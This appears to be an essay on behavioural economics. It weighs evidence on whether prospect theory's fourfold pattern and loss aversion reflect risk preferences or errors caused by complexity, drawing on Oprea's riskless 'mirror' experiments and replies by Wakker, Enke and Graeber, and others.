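Suppose 100 people value two mirrors, one that pays $2.50 for sure and one that pays $22.50 for sure. Eighty of them answer correctly. The other 20 pick an amount at random between $0 and $25, so their answers average $12.50. Both median valuations are correct, but the mean is 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50 for the first mirror and 0.8 × $22.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $20.50 for the second. Judged by the means, the group seems to overvalue the small payment and undervalue the large one, as prospect theory describes for unlikely and likely gains. With losses, the same arithmetic produces the other half of the fourfold pattern.

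Simonsohn calls this measurement error on Data Colada, and the size of some valuations supports that reading. The more comprehension questions people got wrong, the more they tended to pay for a 10% chance of $25. Simonsohn notes that a figure like $11 is too high for prospect theory to explain. The theory's 1992 estimates imply $3.70, whereas random answers would average $12.50.

Oprea counts such answers among the shortcuts he was looking for and suspects that much of the disagreement is about words. But the cause of the error matters outside the laboratory. Random answers average $12.50 only because the range runs from $0 to $25. If it ran from $0 to $5, they would average $2.50, and people would not seem to overvalue the $2.50 mirror on average. We can learn little about how people buy insurance from an error that depends on where a price list starts and ends, but an error that comes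 from the difficulty of valuing a gamble could affect their insurance choices too.

Binary choices help to separate real tendencies from carelessness. They have no middle answer for careless subjects to drift towards, so carelessness can only weaken a real tendency. Suppose 70% of attentive people prefer a 10% chance of $25 to a certain $2.50. If a fifth of all subjects choose at random, the share taking the gamble falls to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%.

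Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems were binary choices, so random answers can't explain the majorities they found. The later replication in 19 countries also suggests that random answers don't explain the patterns. Nilsson and Juslin report in *Replications will not help* that the patterns were strongest in the countries with the highest levels of education. That makes sense if people who struggle with the questions guess more often, because guessing would weaken the patterns.

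The evidence from binary choices between mirrors conflicts. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries, but George Wu found clear differences. If Vieider's result holds up, random answers can't explain the similarity, though payoff confusion still could.

### Two models without a taste for risk

Valuations can also drift towards the middle when everyone is trying. In models of noisy perception, people get only a rough impression of what an option is worth, and they combine it with what they expected beforehand, called the prior. A simple version is:

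estimate = k × impression + (1 − k) × prior mean

k = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The noisier the impression, the smaller k is and the more the person relies on the prior, which is a sensible way to limit errors. If the prior mean is $12.50 and k is 0.8, people will on average estimate $2.50 as $4.50 and $22.50 as $20.50.

These averages are the same as in the example with random answers, where one person in five was far off. But here everyone tends to be off by a little, so the medians move as well.

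The other model starts from cognitive uncertainty, which Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, define as people's uncertainty about which decision is best for them, given their own preferences. Someone works out a rough value, then moves towards a default answer, such as the middle of the range, and moves further the more they doubt that value. The formula can be the same as before, with k falling as doubt rises, but in this model researchers can measure the doubt by asking people how sure they are. The least sure should respond least to changes in the probabilities, and many experiments have found that they do.

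An even simpler mechanism may be enough. Oprea cites work by Pavlo Blavatskyy in which people make random errors but never value a lottery outside the range of its payoffs. Someone who thinks a 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 can then overvalue it by as much as $22.50 but undervalue it by only $2.50. Loss aversion is harder to explain this way. Models of noisy perception can produce it, but only with further assumptions.

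### Does low confidence mean a mistake?

No answer to a risky choice is objectively wrong, so it would be useful if people's doubts revealed their mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues looked for mistakes this way in the group that filled in the tables after making all their choices. These subjects chose the safe option 78% of the time when they rated their confidence at 50 or more out of 100, and 43% of the time when they rated it lower. If low confidence marks mistakes, the mistake is taking the risk, which is the opposite of what the riskless tasks seemed to suggest.

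The researchers then asked 600 other people to rate eight possible reasons for their doubts. In half of the risky choices, the top reason was that they couldn't know what they would get. Reasons that cast doubt on the decision itself, such as having used a mental shortcut, ranked first in only 22% of risky choices, compared with 52% of riskless ones. The researchers conclude that people often express low confidence because the gamble might turn out badly, even when they don't think they chose badly.

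Enke and Graeber suspected that these subjects actually meant that the risk made it hard to decide. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. The question covered 303 decisions in which not knowing the payoff was the top reason for doubt. In 74% of these decisions, people said that not knowing made them unsure which option they preferred. In the rest, they said they simply didn't know how much money they would get.

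Enke and Graeber also analysed 948 choices between a lottery and a sure amount from a larger dataset, in which people faced the same choice five times in a row. The more widely a lottery's payoffs varied, the more inconsistent people's choices were (a correlation of 0.53).

The 74% is suggestive, but people who had never thought about the distinction may have picked the fuller of the two explanations. Another result fits the first interpretation better. Bernheim and colleagues estimate that people had doubts and blamed them mainly on the unknown payoff 50% of the time when they chose a lottery over a sure amount, but 26% of the time when they chose the sure amount. If risk only made the options hard to compare, it shouldn't matter so much which one they picked. Both interpretations are probably partly right.

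The two sides are closer than they seem. Enke and Graeber deny that cognitive uncertainty is a general test for mistakes, and they admit that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about this. They suggest a middle position, in which people may be unsure of their own attitude to risk and still choose as well as possible with the information they have. Such a choice isn't a mistake, but it also doesn't reveal a settled preference. This weakens one of Oprea's supporting arguments, because people's doubts about their valuations don't by themselves show that the valuations are wrong.

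### Wakker's objection

Wakker accepts that people can misvalue riskless payments in the classical pattern, but argues that this would count against prospect theory only if Kahneman and Tversky had claimed that the pattern was rational or required risk. Wakker cites their original papers to show that they claimed neither.

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", and in 1986 they called prospect theory "unabashedly descriptive". They also based it on how people perceive things in general. People judge brightness, loudness and temperature relative to what they are used to, and a change of a given size matters less the further it is from that starting point. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to judge money the same way. They based the shape of the value function on how people respond to riskless gains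 and losses, then proposed that it would also hold for risky choices.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman applied the idea of diminishing sensitivity to probability, which has two natural starting points, impossibility and certainty. People notice a change in probability most when it is close to one of these points, so the weighting curve is steep at the ends and flat in the middle.

If the pattern comes from perception, it should also appear in riskless tasks. Wakker therefore argues that Oprea's findings support prospect theory as a description of behavior, and that complexity helps explain probability weighting and loss aversion rather than replacing them. He says that risk preferences may share many features with other preferences but are still risk preferences, just as humans share most of their genes with other apes but are still human.

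Much of this depends on what "preference" means. If it means the ranking that is good for a person, as in Oprea's footnote, then saying that the classical pattern doesn't reflect preferences only repeats what Kahneman and Tversky said. If it means whatever people choose, the statement is false, because people do choose this way. Wakker lists 14 passages in Oprea's article with this ambiguity. He also checked the 35 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the article by April 2025 and found no awareness of the problem in any of them.

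Wakker is right about Kahneman and Tversky, and Oprea agrees that it is hard to read their 1979 paper any other way. But the claim is still informative on Oprea's definition, because Kahneman and Tversky said that the pattern was irrational, and mirrors are a way to test that. Some economists still disagree with Kahneman and Tversky. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, for example, argue in a 2024 working paper that the common ratio effect comes from true preferences.

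Whether mirrors support prospect theory also depends on why people misvalue them. Misperception would support the theory, but random answers or confusion about payoffs would not. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1986 that incentives do more to prevent errors of attention and effort than errors of perception. The fourfold pattern was weaker among Oprea's supervised, better-paid students, which suggests that lack of effort explains part of the pattern in the main sample, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

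### Prediction, explanation and policy

It helps to ask separately whether prospect theory predicts choices, why people make those choices, and whether policymakers should respect them.

Oprea's subjects valued lotteries much as prospect theory predicts, so his results do little to undermine its predictions. The results may, however, change where economists expect the theory to work. If the difficulty of valuing lotteries causes the pattern, clearer descriptions of a gamble should weaken it, and it should also appear with some riskless products that are hard to value.

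A theory can predict people's choices well without correctly explaining why they make them. Nilsson and Juslin point out that a formula can fit the average of a group while misdescribing the people in it. Individuals typically show not much more than half of the paradoxes that prospect theory predicts, and simulations using quite different mechanisms can reproduce the 1979 results.

The policy question matters most when people pay a lot for protection. Suppose someone pays $4.50 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25, an expected loss of $2.50. If the extra $2 buys peace of mind, a policymaker should count that as a benefit. If the person has misjudged what the protection is worth, clearer information or a price cap might help. Oprea favors the second view, arguing that the anomalies "tell us little about tastes for risk or loss" and that economists shouldn't accommodate them when they assess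 welfare or design policy.

Wakker replies that prospect theory is useful for welfare analysis even if the pattern is irrational, because economists need a model of a bias to correct for it. He developed such corrections with Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto in 2001. A simple version replaces the decision weight with the true probability and keeps the value function.

| Lottery | Expected value | Certainty equivalent from the 1992 estimates | After removing probability weighting |
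|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 | $1.83 |
| 90% chance of $25 | $22.50 | $17.00 | $22.18 |

The corrected person is slightly risk averse in both cases. The theory is useful for making these corrections, but the economist still has to decide how much to correct. The last 32 cents of undervaluation in the second row come from the curved value function, and Wakker thinks that such curvature also partly reflects how people perceive numbers.

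The correction also assumes that probability weighting is a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues propose judging such cases by whether the choice is improvable, meaning that someone with the same information and goals who could always find the best option would choose differently. Even shortcuts that are sensible for one busy person count as improvable, because a planner could do the calculation once for many people. But they want strong evidence before anyone overrides a choice, since overruling a sound decision is worse than missing a mistake.

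Their own evidence doesn't meet that standard for risk aversion. Subjects who had filled in the tables correctly beforehand chose the safe option over a lottery 75% of the time, compared with 67% when they had made an error, so misunderstanding the options doesn't explain the subjects' caution. This doesn't prove that the caution was wise, because the same check missed about a quarter of the wrong choices in riskless tasks.

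Oprea is right that economists shouldn't treat the price someone puts on a lottery as a direct measure of welfare. But his evidence doesn't justify ignoring the price. Even if someone undervalues a lottery and its mirror by the same amount, nobody can tell how much of the lottery's shortfall comes from a mistake and how much from a dislike of risk.

Showing that complexity affects people's choices wouldn't show that those choices are mistakes. *Simplicity and Risk* (Puri, 2025) treats a liking for simple options as a preference in its own right. In Puri's experiments, people wanted more compensation for risk when a lottery was more complex, even when its mean, variance and other statistical moments stayed the same. They also chose clearly worse options more often as complexity increased, which is harder to defend as a preference.

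### Are many biases the same error?

Oprea suggests that people may respond too weakly to the details of anything complex, and that this could explain many biases. The closest parallel to his mirrors is in delay discounting, which means valuing money less the later it arrives. A consistent person might discount money by the same percentage for every month of waiting. In experiments, people often seem to discount much more per month over short delays than over long ones. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and have often attributed it to a special taste for having things now.

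Enke, Graeber and Oprea kept the arithmetic but removed the waiting by having subjects value payments that shrank by a percentage several times over but arrived immediately. Insensitivity could look like impatience if, for example, $100 shrinks by 5% at each step and a person's estimate is 70% of the true value plus 30% of a $50 default.

| Number of 5% cuts | True value | Person's estimate | Cut per step implied by the estimate |
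|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95.00 | $81.50 | 18.5% |
| 12 | $54.04 | $52.83 | 5.2% |
| 24 | $29.20 | $35.44 | 4.2% |

This person looks extremely impatient at first and much more patient later, although nobody has to wait for anything.

Enke and Graeber give four reasons to regard hyperbolic discounting of money as a mistake. People who discounted more hyperbolically made similar errors in the tasks without delays, expressed more doubt, and contradicted themselves more often. Making the problems more complex also led people to discount more hyperbolically. This last finding is especially useful because it doesn't depend on what people's doubts mean or on whether they understood the tasks without delays. It shows that complexity can increase the bias, but some of the bias could still be a preference. The conclusion is also limited to money, so it may not apply to putting off a chore or giving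 in to temptation.

Researchers have found similar insensitivity in how hard people work for different rates of pay and in how they judge public policies that differ in scale. People also tend to read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence, much as probability weighting has them overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

Complexity could be used to explain anything unless researchers can measure it before people choose. Data Colada complains that Oprea doesn't specify exactly how complexity changes valuations. Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang have made progress by measuring how strongly a choice forces people to trade one advantage against another. Choosing between $8 and $10 involves no trade-off, but choosing between a sure $10 and a gamble that may pay more or less does. Enke and Graeber report that people's uncertainty rises with this measure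 in choices between lotteries, between payments at different times, and between goods with several features.

This is good evidence that similar difficulties arise in different kinds of decisions, but people don't always respond to them in the same way. In Bernheim and colleagues' experiments, less confident people responded more weakly to changes in the riskless options but more strongly to changes in the risky ones. Enke, Graeber and Oprea themselves found that the link between doubt and bias varies widely across tasks and sometimes reverses.

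Complexity can also make people cautious, as Puri's subjects were. Insensitivity alone would make people overvalue some complex options and undervalue others, whereas caution would make them undervalue complex options in general. Loss aversion in mirrors looks more like caution, because people chose a plainly stated $0 over small certain gains that they had to calculate.
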